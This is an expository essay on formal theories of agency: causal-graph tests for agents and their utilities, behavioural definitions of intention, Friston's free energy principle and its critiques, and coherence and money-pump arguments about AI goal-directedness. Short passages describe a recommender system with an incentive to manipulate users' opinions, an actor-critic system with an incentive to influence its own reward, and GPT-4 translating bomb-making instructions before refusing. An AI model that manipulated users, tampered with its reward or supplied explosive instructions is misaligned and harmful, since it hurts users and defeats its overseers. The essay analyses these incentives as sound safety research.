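In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and moves left or right without knowing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

A *causal graph* has an arrow from A to B if changing A from outside (an *intervention*) changes B when everything else is held fixed. Here the arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to its utility. Lifting the mouse onto the right-hand square affects whether it gets the cheese, but not which way it chose to go.

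The same graph would describe a mouse that goes to the right by reflex. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism* variable, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy, the mechanism for its position is the slipperiness of the floor, and the mechanism for its utility is how often the cheese is on each side. A *mechanised causal graph* includes the mechanism variables and any arrows between them.

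With repeated trials, changing a mechanism means changing every trial from now on, for example by putting the cheese mostly on the left, and waiting until the mouse has finished learning. Moving the cheese in a single later trial is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt to it.

The table gives the mouse's chance of getting the cheese in the original world and after three changes to the mechanisms.

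| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that cheese is on the right | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that learns will switch sides when either the floor or the cheese changes, so arrows run from both mechanisms to its policy. A mouse with a fixed reflex to go right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time in the original world, as often as the learner does, and MEG gives both mice the maximum of 0.69 nats. But retraining doesn't change the reflex, so no arrow leads to the second mouse's policy, and by this test that mouse makes no decisions.

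The learner cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. An experimenter can show this by handing out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, after which the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general rule. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is *terminal* if

- V's mechanism still responds to W's when W no longer affects anything else, and
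- V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy is terminal because nothing else in the model depends on the mouse's utility, and because the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is if its choices no longer affect where it ends up. The requirement about V's effects excludes responses that have nothing to do with consequences. For example, if cold air from the ice stiffened one of the mouse's legs and made it veer left, the mouse would keep veering even when its choices didn't affect where it ended up.

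The procedure labels V a decision and W a utility, and assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. For the learner, it finds one decision (which way to go) and one utility (the cheese).

### What the theorems assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram of agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, in which decisions affect utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
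2. Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
3. When policies tie, an agent always chooses between them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Two further theorems concern translation between diagrams of agents and mechanised graphs. Converting a diagram into a mechanised graph and back returns the original diagram. Converting a mechanised graph into a diagram and back returns the original graph if that graph came from agents that meet the assumptions and every mechanism that responds to others receives at least one terminal arrow.

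No real mouse satisfies the second assumption. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds a decision if the experimenter's changes matter enough to alter the agent's policy, but it may also label other things as decisions. The fourth assumption rules out these false positives by stipulating that only decisions adapt in this way. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds ideal agents where they exist, but not that a borderline system that passes the test is an agent in any other sense.

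Kenton and colleagues also give cases where the first assumption fails. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the procedure treats them as a single agent. It also misses an agent whose choices serve its own utility only through its reputation. For example, someone who gains nothing from a lawsuit may still benefit from being known to sue, because other people then behave differently.

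### Mistakes in earlier models

Researchers use diagrams of decisions and utilities to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence, and they usually rely on judgement to draw these diagrams. In 2021, Tom Everitt and others used one to analyse a recommender system, which might learn to nudge people towards extreme views because their clicks then become easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. In their diagram, the user's later opinions did not affect the reward, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change them.

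But developers commonly build such models from data on past users. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the predictions and then the system's policy. The mechanised graph includes this path, which is missing from the original diagram. Kenton and colleagues think the proposal was probably meant to use a different way of predicting clicks, but the diagram was ambiguous. They conclude that such diagrams are reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision's responds to other mechanisms.

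Another example is a learning system in which a *critic* estimates the reward for each action and an *actor* picks the action with the best estimate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that one could reasonably draw a diagram with the critic as the only agent, which would imply that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. The procedure identifies the actor as an agent too, because it adapts to the critic's estimates. A coarser model that treats the whole system as one agent is also accurate, and in that model the system does have an incentive to influence the reward.

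### Who does the adapting

In Levine's example, a thermostat doesn't adapt if its output starts to cool the room instead of heating it, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but its training process is. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

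In a comment on zac_kenton's (2022) AI Alignment Forum summary of the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. By the same reasoning, a bottle cap together with its manufacturer is an agent, because the manufacturer would make wider caps for wider bottles. The test still excludes the rock, but almost anything designed or evolved will pass if we include enough of its history. Everitt hoped to define "proper agents", which adapt without having to be redesigned or evolve again. He expected humans to qualify and thought that an ant probably would not.

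In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) hold that a system can have agency only if its own past activity changes the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. Simple reflexes and thermostats do not meet this condition. The learning mouse does, but a spring that weakens with use might too, so they call the condition necessary but not sufficient.

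A yes-or-no test also does not measure the large differences between the systems that pass. In a follow-up post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the paper, suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and how wide a range of changes it can handle. For example, a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. If each intervention had a timescale, one could say that the thermostat adapts over years of product design but not overnight.

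### Mechanisms in practice

Carey objected more broadly that the test works well once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but no formal rule makes this division for a physical system. Everitt pointed to an appendix that derives the division from repetition. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Its policy in round two depends on which machine it chose in round one and what it won. If we leave out the first round's choice and winnings, the model has a direct arrow from the machines' payout rates to the program's policy. The modeller needs to know only the ordinary variables and where each round begins.

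The boundary between rounds separates mechanisms from ordinary variables if policies change only between rounds. In a comment on the forum post *Discovering Agents*, a reader objects that people can change their policy because of a single event, and that others anticipate this, so the separation fails. The reader also argues that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through its ordinary variable. This argument seems too strong for the slipperiness of a floor, which an experimenter can change with sand, but it is a more serious problem for reflexes, since nobody can rerun human evolution.

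The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Kenton estimated that the number of steps grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But for each pair, the procedure as written may have to try every combination of values of the other variables, which means 256 combinations per pair when there are ten two-valued variables. Everitt replied that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist.

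The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a model contains a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. The blueprint is then a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision; leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility. Kenton expected that the choice of variables would seldom affect whether a model contains any agent, but had no results to show this.

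### The outcomes that explain a choice

The same kind of experiment can help identify what an agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 10 and losing the garage costs him 3, so the fire is worth 7 to him. If he were guaranteed the insurance anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

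An agent can have several reasons for one choice. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, and she also ends up on a mailing list. If each benefit is worth 3 and the donation costs 4, donating has a net value of 5. If Alice were guaranteed one of the benefits even if she kept the money, keeping it would be worth only 3, but with any two guaranteed it would be worth 6. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good as the actual choice, and they count every outcome in such a set as intended. Alice intends all three benefits because each belongs to such a pair, but she doesn't intend to join the mailing list, which adds no value.

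There is a proof that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision causes that outcome and the outcome affects its utility. This helps explain why Scheffler's cat, crouching at an empty mouse hole, is after a mouse and not cream. The cat would go after cream if some appeared, but in its model, crouching by a hole never produces cream, whereas it does lead to a catch when a mouse is inside. This solution requires knowing how the cat represents the world, and the behavioural theories were meant to work without that sort of information.

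Ward and colleagues also offer a version based on behaviour alone, in which an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome makes the agent change its policy. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places no longer headed for the end when they put a coin in front of it.

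A test on the language model GPT-4 was harder to interpret. The model translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the extra sentence shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, and an experimenter who sees only the replies may not be able to detect the other effect.

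### Agency as unpredictable action

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define agency without asking whether a system would adapt. Let S be the state that the system uses to act, A its action and S′ the next state. They set three conditions:

- *Choice:* H(A | S) > 0, so the state does not completely determine the action.
- *Effect:* I(A; S′ | S) > 0, so knowing the action helps to predict the next state, even for someone who already knows the current one.
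- *Asymmetry:* H(S′ | S, A) ≠ H(S, A | S′), so predicting forwards and inferring backwards leave different amounts of uncertainty.

The asymmetry condition adds little to the others. The difference between its two sides is

H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) = H(S′) − H(S, A) = H(S′) − H(S) − H(A | S)

Once a system has settled down, its next state is as varied as its current one, so H(S′) = H(S) and the difference is −H(A | S). Any settled system that meets the choice condition therefore also meets this one.

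A lamp switch driven by coin flips meets all three. Every minute a device tosses a fair coin and turns the lamp on for heads and off for tails. The lamp's current state doesn't help predict the toss, so H(A | S) is 1 bit. The toss determines the next state, so the effect is also 1 bit, and the asymmetry is −1 bit. Hafez and colleagues also measure *bi-predictability*, the information that state and action give about the next state, divided by the sum of the three variables' entropies. The lamp's value is 1/3, very close to the 0.33 they report for trained agents controlling a simulated running robot.

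They do not claim that such a system is intelligent, which in their theory also requires it to learn, to monitor its own learning and to change what it can observe and do. Their quantities may also be useful for detecting disturbances. In the robot simulations, monitoring them detected 89 per cent of disturbances, compared with 44 per cent for monitoring the reward. As a definition of agency, though, the conditions classify systems in nearly the opposite way to Kenton and colleagues' test. If somebody rewires the lamp so that heads turns it off, the coin lands just as before, so by that test the switch makes no decisions. A chess program that always plays the same move in a given position fails the choice condition, and so does the mouse once it has learned to go right every time.

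## The free energy principle

Kenton and colleagues identify an agent by changing the consequences of its actions and watching whether it adapts. The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts instead with the physics of anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. His *free energy principle* holds that every such thing behaves as if it were inferring what is happening outside it and acting to remain in the states it expects to occupy. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), the 2006 version rested on the claim that a system must keep its entropy low. Friston and others later rebuilt the argument on statistical physics, as in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019).

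In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) start from the assumption that things exist and ask what they must then do, whereas many biological theories try to explain what things must do in order to exist.

### Random motion and surprise

The construction begins with a state x that changes partly by rule and partly by chance:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

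The *flow* f gives the speed and direction in which the state x would move without noise, and ω is the noise. Friston assumes that the system settles into a *steady state*, in which x keeps moving but its probability distribution p(x) stops changing. The *surprise* of a state is S(x) = −ln p(x), the quantity defined in the first section but in nats instead of bits.

Suppose the ball in the valley sits in thick syrup, so it has no momentum, while somebody shakes the valley at random. Let its flow be f(x) = −x and the strength of the noise be Γ = 1. The distribution of its position settles into a bell curve proportional to exp(−x²/2), so its surprise is x²/2 plus a constant. The slope of the surprise at x is x, and the flow is minus that slope, so the ball always drifts towards less surprising positions.

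A standard result extends this to other systems with a steady state. Leaving out a correction term,

f = −Γ∇S + Q∇S

where ∇S is the slope of the surprise. The first part of the flow runs downhill and opposes the scattering effect of the noise. The second, called *solenoidal*, circulates among equally surprising states, and it keeps the system out of equilibrium, as living things are. None of this means that the ball dislikes surprise. Its probable positions are simply the ones to which its motion tends to take it.

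### The Markov blanket

So far the system has no inside or outside. Friston separates them with a *Markov blanket*, a concept from Judea Pearl's work on probability in the 1980s. For someone who already knows the state of the blanket, learning about one side gives no further information about the other:

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

The blanket consists of *sensory* states and *active* states. In the simplest arrangement, the outside influences the sensory states but not the active states, and the inside influences the active states but not the sensory states. In a single cell, the sensory states could be those of the membrane's surface, and the active states those of the filaments beneath it that move the cell. The blanket need not be a physical surface. For a brain looking at an object, it could consist of the activity of the retina and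 the eye muscles.

### Beliefs and free energy

Internal and external states usually remain correlated through the blanket. Each blanket state corresponds to a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston pairs the two and treats the internal state as encoding that distribution, as a belief about the outside. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) explains the intuition with the example of a bacterium, which can maintain its steady state against disturbances only if its internal states in some sense model what lies outside it.

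Suppose the water around a bacterium is either rich or poor in sugar, with equal probability. A receptor fires with probability 0.9 in rich water and 0.1 in poor water, and it has just fired. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the water is rich is now 0.9. This corrected probability is the *posterior*. If the bacterium's internal state encodes a belief q about the water, its *variational free energy* is

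F = D(q ‖ posterior) − ln p(firing)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. So F is never lower than the surprise of the signal. The receptor fires half the time overall, so the surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats.

The same quantity also equals the divergence of the belief from the prior (*complexity*) plus the average surprise of the signal under the belief (*inaccuracy*):

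| Belief that the water is rich | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The figures are rounded. Staying at 50:50 ignores the evidence, and being certain goes beyond it. The correct posterior has the lowest free energy.

Complexity and inaccuracy depend only on the prior and on how each kind of water affects the receptor. Calculating the surprise directly requires summing over every possible cause of the signal, which is easy with two kinds of water but usually impractical in a realistic world, so statisticians minimise free energy instead. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out that the name comes from an analogy and that the quantity is not a physical free energy.

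### Active inference

Revising the belief can lower the bacterium's free energy to 0.69 nats but no further, because that is the surprise of the signal, and only a different signal could change it. Here neither signal would be better, since the receptor is as likely to fire as not. But suppose the bacterium normally spends 95 per cent of its time in rich water, and that this is its prior. The receptor then fires 86 per cent of the time, so firing has a surprise of 0.15 nats and silence has a surprise of 1.97. A bacterium that swims on whenever its receptor is silent will lower its surprise, and it will seem to an onlooker to be searching for sugar.

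Friston calls this *active inference*. Perception reduces free energy by changing beliefs, action reduces it by changing the world, and goals are modeled as prior expectations about outcomes. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems, gave Filan an example in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. If he predicts that he will be holding a cup of tea but his hand is empty, he can either correct the prediction or pick up a cup.

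Filan objected that beliefs and desires seem to work in opposite directions. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, whereas a desire should lead the person to change the world. Somebody who expects to see a cup in his hand should not be satisfied by looking at a picture of one. Kulveit answered that the brain infers which muscle positions are most likely, given that it will be holding the cup, and then fills in the details much as it does in vision. He also said that some expectations are *fixed priors*, which experience cannot revise. An animal that is getting cold cannot learn to expect a lower body temperature, so it has to warm up. Over time a person also learns to expect to be wearing a sweater in cold weather, and that expectation works as a goal too.

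Without fixed priors, Kulveit said, such a system would explore a little and otherwise try to make its environment more predictable. This partly answers Filan, because a fixed expectation functions as a desire. But the equations don't specify which expectations are fixed; in Kulveit's account, evolution determines that.

A simulation by Friston and colleagues shows how a false belief can act as a goal. Their simulated arm has a model in which a series of invisible points attract its finger in turn, and each point's pull rises and fades like a population of predators or prey. The points don't exist, and the arm obeys Newton's laws. But it moves to produce the sensations its model predicts, and the resulting path looks like handwriting.

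### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores a belief about signals that have already arrived. To choose between policies, the system also has to consider signals that each policy would bring later. Active inference scores a policy by its *expected free energy*, and the lower the score the better:

G = D(predicted states ‖ preferred states) + average of −ln p(signal | state)

The first term, *risk*, is how far the expected outcomes diverge from the preferred ones. The second, *ambiguity*, is how uncertain the signals would be even if one knew the state of the world.

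Suppose the bacterium's preferences still assign probability 0.95 to rich water, and it can swim to one of three places. In place A, its receptor is useless because it fires half the time in either kind of water.

| Place | Chance of rich water | Receptor | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Useless | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.7 | 90% reliable | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.5 | 90% reliable | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

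It chooses B, giving up some chance of sugar for a place where its receptor works. If only risk counted, it would choose A.

Friston and colleagues also write the score as an expected cost minus an expected gain in information. The cost is the goal-seeking part and is high when a policy leads to outcomes that the prior makes improbable. The information gain is how much the signals would change the system's beliefs about the world. The receptor would provide 0.32 nats on average in place B and none in place A. When there is nothing to learn, only expected utility maximisation remains, with the log probability of an outcome as its utility.

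In another of their simulations, an agent looks at a picture through a small moving window. Its three hypotheses are that the picture shows a face upright, upside down or turned on its side. It chooses eight eye movements by expected free energy, avoids looking straight back at places it has just seen, and grows more confident that the face is upright. Choosing by expected free energy also steers such an agent away from sitting in a dark room, where the signals would be uninformative, unless it prefers dark rooms strongly enough.

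### Objections to the mathematics

The states between the inside and the outside don't always form a Markov blanket, even if the inside and outside never influence each other directly. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) prove this in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. One of their examples has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, and the internal and external variables interact only through the other two. For any given values of those two, the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15. The blanket's present state doesn't record its past, but the internal and external variables are both still affected by what passed through it earlier, so each gives information about the other. In another example, the inside and outside influence each other directly but are independent given the blanket.

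Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a related criticism in 2022. According to *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), they argued that writers on the principle confuse Pearl's blanket, which is a pattern in a probability distribution, with Friston's, which also restricts how influence flows through a system. Finding the statistical pattern in a model does not establish that there is a boundary in the world, such as a membrane.

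Biehl and colleagues also criticize the inference from internal states to beliefs. An earlier version of the principle assigned each internal state a belief about the outside. They show that for some systems no set of beliefs fits the equations, and that even beliefs that do fit can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. They accept that newer versions avoid these counterexamples by using the *most likely* internal state for each state of the blanket. But that state depends only on the blanket, so the blanket already contains all the information in the supposed belief. The system's actual internal state may also spend little time near the most likely one.

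In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston and two co-authors replied that a blanket requires some of the solenoidal couplings to be zero. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues found that in very simple systems, where all influences are linear and weak, the conditions for a blanket hold only for a narrow range of settings. One condition is that the sensor influences the world as strongly as the world influences the sensor, which is not true of an eye and the things it sees.

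Aguilera and colleagues' other objection is that the principle's equations give the average rate at which a state changes, whereas describing the system as making inferences requires the rate at which the most likely state changes. Suppose a room is usually at 20°C and its thermometer reads 20°C. The temperature is as likely to be rising as falling, so its average rate of change at that reading is zero. But if the reading then climbs to 21°C, the most likely temperature climbs with it. In their weakly coupled systems, when the solenoidal conditions hold, the average rate of change is zero to a first approximation, but the rate of change of the most likely state is not.

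Defenders have replied that the system performs inference only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which reveals little about what any one animal will do. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the older equations were ambiguous about how the most likely state changes, but think the critics misinterpreted the relation between surprise and free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum.

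A more substantial fix considers whole paths instead of states at a single moment. If neither side of the blanket directly influences the other, and their sources of noise are independent, then their paths are independent given the starting states and the blanket's complete history. This result doesn't require a steady state, and the history supplies information missing from the blanket's present state. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) combines this approach with moving blankets to handle flames and organisms, whose boundaries shift. It is still disputed whether blankets can define objects in general, especially when a lot of matter crosses the boundary, as *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) notes.

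Friston and colleagues address the problem of averages with *precise particles*, which have almost no noise in their own motion. Such a system always follows its most likely path given what it senses, so the average also describes the individual. They argue that large groups of neurons qualify even though single neurons are noisy. In Aguilera and colleagues' systems, however, removing the noise made the two rates agree only if the agent observed its surroundings without affecting them.

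These disputes are about whether agents that minimise free energy must arise wherever something persists. The disputes don't affect researchers who simply build such an agent, as Biehl and colleagues acknowledge.

### Distinguishing agents from other things

Even if its proofs are sound, a principle that covers every persisting thing does not distinguish a mouse from a stone. Critics in 2021 called the reasoning behind it the "Markov blanket trick". They argued that once a modeller has imposed a blanket, any dynamics can be described as inference, so it is hard to see what would count against the principle. The description also works in reverse, so if a mouse infers its surroundings, they also infer the mouse. Friston and colleagues observe that one could swap the labels "internal" and "external" and describe the outside as tracking the inside in the same way.

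They accept much of the criticism. They call the principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which lets someone calculate a ball's path but doesn't explain how to throw one. In their view, there is a falsifiable theory only once someone proposes a specific model of how a particular system's sensations arise.

In the physical version of the free energy principle, a system's preferred states are by definition its probable ones, so a mouse that gets the cheese one time in ten would prefer not to get it. This is the triviality problem again, with a probability distribution in place of a utility function. A modeller can avoid it by specifying the preferences beforehand, because the system can then fail to achieve them and its behaviour can count against the model.

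Friston and colleagues offer several ways to distinguish among the things the principle covers. In its straightforward form, the principle applies only to systems whose internal states and active states each outnumber their sensory states. Precision, meaning low noise in a system's motion, is meant to separate living things from candle flames. But planets also move with very little noise, and Friston and colleagues themselves associate precise particles with classical mechanics.

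They also suggest that agents differ in how far ahead they plan. This is closer to what most people mean by agency, since predicting a planet's orbit doesn't require any mention of alternative actions and their consequences. But Friston and colleagues derive the appearance of planning for every precise particle, so the mouse is distinguished by how far into the future a model must extend to describe it. This is a matter of degree, and it resembles Dennett's question of whether ascribing a goal helps to predict behaviour.

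Some recent papers no longer use the Markov blanket to identify agents. According to *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, even the claim about inference requires both a blanket and a smooth relation between the expected internal and external states. *A Matter of Time* (2026) keeps blankets and active inference as "derived redescriptions" of a system's organisation, but denies that having a blanket makes something alive, autonomous or an agent. It bases agency on measurement, control and *organisational closure*, which means roughly that a system's parts produce and maintain one another.

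## Coherent preferences and expected utility

In the physical version of the free energy principle, a system's preferred states are the ones it usually occupies. Expected utility theory instead takes an agent's preferences as given, whether or not the agent ever satisfies them, and specifies when they amount to pursuing a single numerical goal. The standard result, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), is that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

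### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X. It is indifferent between them if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two lotteries, so X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
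- *Transitivity.* If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence.* Adding the same chance of something else to both sides preserves a preference. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity.* No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

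X ≽ Y exactly when E[u] under X ≥ E[u] under Y

The proof shows how to find u. Suppose a mouse prefers cheese to a crumb and a crumb to nothing. Set u(cheese) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0, and let the mouse choose between a certain crumb and a gamble that gives cheese with probability p and nothing otherwise. By independence, the gamble improves as p rises. By continuity, the mouse prefers the gamble when p is close enough to 1, and the crumb when p is close enough to 0. At one probability in between, it prefers neither, so by completeness it is indifferent. If that probability is 0.3, then u(crumb) = 0.3.

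Now consider a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of a crumb and a 10 per cent chance of cheese. The axioms together imply that we can replace the crumb with a 30 per cent chance of cheese without making the lottery better or worse for the mouse. The lottery is then a simple gamble for cheese with probability

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37

which is its expected utility. Every other lottery reduces to a gamble for cheese in the same way. Since the mouse always wants the higher chance of cheese, it ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

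Other starting values for cheese and nothing would give a function v = au + b, where a > 0, and only functions of this form represent the same preferences. Utility is therefore unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which also differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, whereas Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives the agent's utilities and probabilities from its preferences among actions with uncertain results. Neither theorem implies that the agent calculates anything, and neither gives it a reason to satisfy the axioms.

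### Money pumps

The best-known reason is that an agent that violates the axioms can lose money and get nothing in return. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Call the cups with one, two and three lumps A, B and C. Then A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. No utility function fits these preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

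Suppose the drinker starts with A and will pay 1 for any swap to a preferred cup.

| Trade | Cup afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | 1 |
| C for B | B | 2 |
| B for A | A | 3 |

The drinker ends with the original cup, 3 poorer, and the seller can start again.

A drinker who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this. Accepting the second trade would lead to accepting the third and ending up with A, at a total cost of 3. The drinker therefore stops after the first trade, having paid 1 for C, and prefers that to A. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that works even on someone who plans ahead. In such a pump, the seller first offers to leave for a payment of 1. If the drinker refuses, the seller will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if the drinker refuses again, to swap A for C. The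 drinker would accept the last swap, so refusing B means getting C. Because the drinker prefers B to C, they would accept B, so refusing to pay means getting B. But the drinker prefers A to B by enough to pay 1, and so pays to keep A, which they already had.

This argument supports the part of transitivity that forbids cycles of strict preference. Someone who cares only about taste can violate transitivity without such a cycle, by being indifferent between A and B and between B and C but preferring C to A. If any small charge breaks an indifference, we can create a cycle by charging 1 penny for B and 2 pence for C. The person then prefers A to B and B to C, but still prefers C to A. Gustafsson treats indifference that small charges don't break the same way he treats incomplete preferences, so his full argument for transitivity depends on completeness.

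Preferences that violate independence can also be exploited by a money pump. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, because the gamble could leave them with nothing. They also prefer a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because now they might get nothing either way. The second pair of options is the first pair with each chance of winning multiplied by 2/3, so independence requires the same preference in both. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that u($1m) is more than half of u($3m), and the second implies that it is less than half.

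To exploit this person, a dealer splits their one-in-three chance of $3 million into two stages. With probability 2/3, they will get a ticket that pays $3 million half the time. The dealer then offers to exchange the ticket, if they get it, for $1 million. They foresee that they would accept, which would turn their gamble into the two-in-three chance of $1 million that they like less. So they pay the dealer a little to withdraw the offer, although they could have kept the original gamble for free by refusing the exchange.

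Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against people who violate continuity. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but would accept no risk of sudden death to get the second, violates the axiom. That person would pay some fixed amount to remove any risk of death, however small. Gustafsson considers this irrational, but grants that the principle it violates may be less plausible than the principle against paying for what one could keep for free.

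### From exploitable agents to capable ones

Gustafsson argues that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, whereas AI researchers have used similar arguments to predict what advanced AI will be like. Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) claims to derive expected utility from the absence of "vulnerabilities", flaws that make a system lose resources without benefit. A system that can improve itself has a reason to remove them. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about agents in general. An agent that pays a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back has a flaw that whatever is optimising the agent could correct.

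The argument that capable agents will be goal-directed needs three claims:

- An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to lose things it values and get nothing in return.
- Self-improvement, training or competition will remove such losses from capable agents.
- An agent that maximises expected utility is goal-directed in a sense that helps to predict what it will do.

Whether something will remove the losses depends partly on circumstance. If nobody ever runs a money pump on the agent, nothing will correct its preferences or put it at a disadvantage. This doesn't matter to Gustafsson, who holds that whether preferences are rational shouldn't depend on luck, but it does matter for predicting what preferences an agent will have.

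Rohin Shah rejects the claim about goal-directedness because any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, by the construction given in the first section. We therefore can't predict what an agent will do just from learning that it maximises one. His objection also applies to the money pump. If the coffee drinker most wants to go round the circle of trades and pay at each step, the drinker has spent the 3 on what they wanted. The 3 is a loss only if we assume that the drinker cares about money and the final cup, and not about the route.

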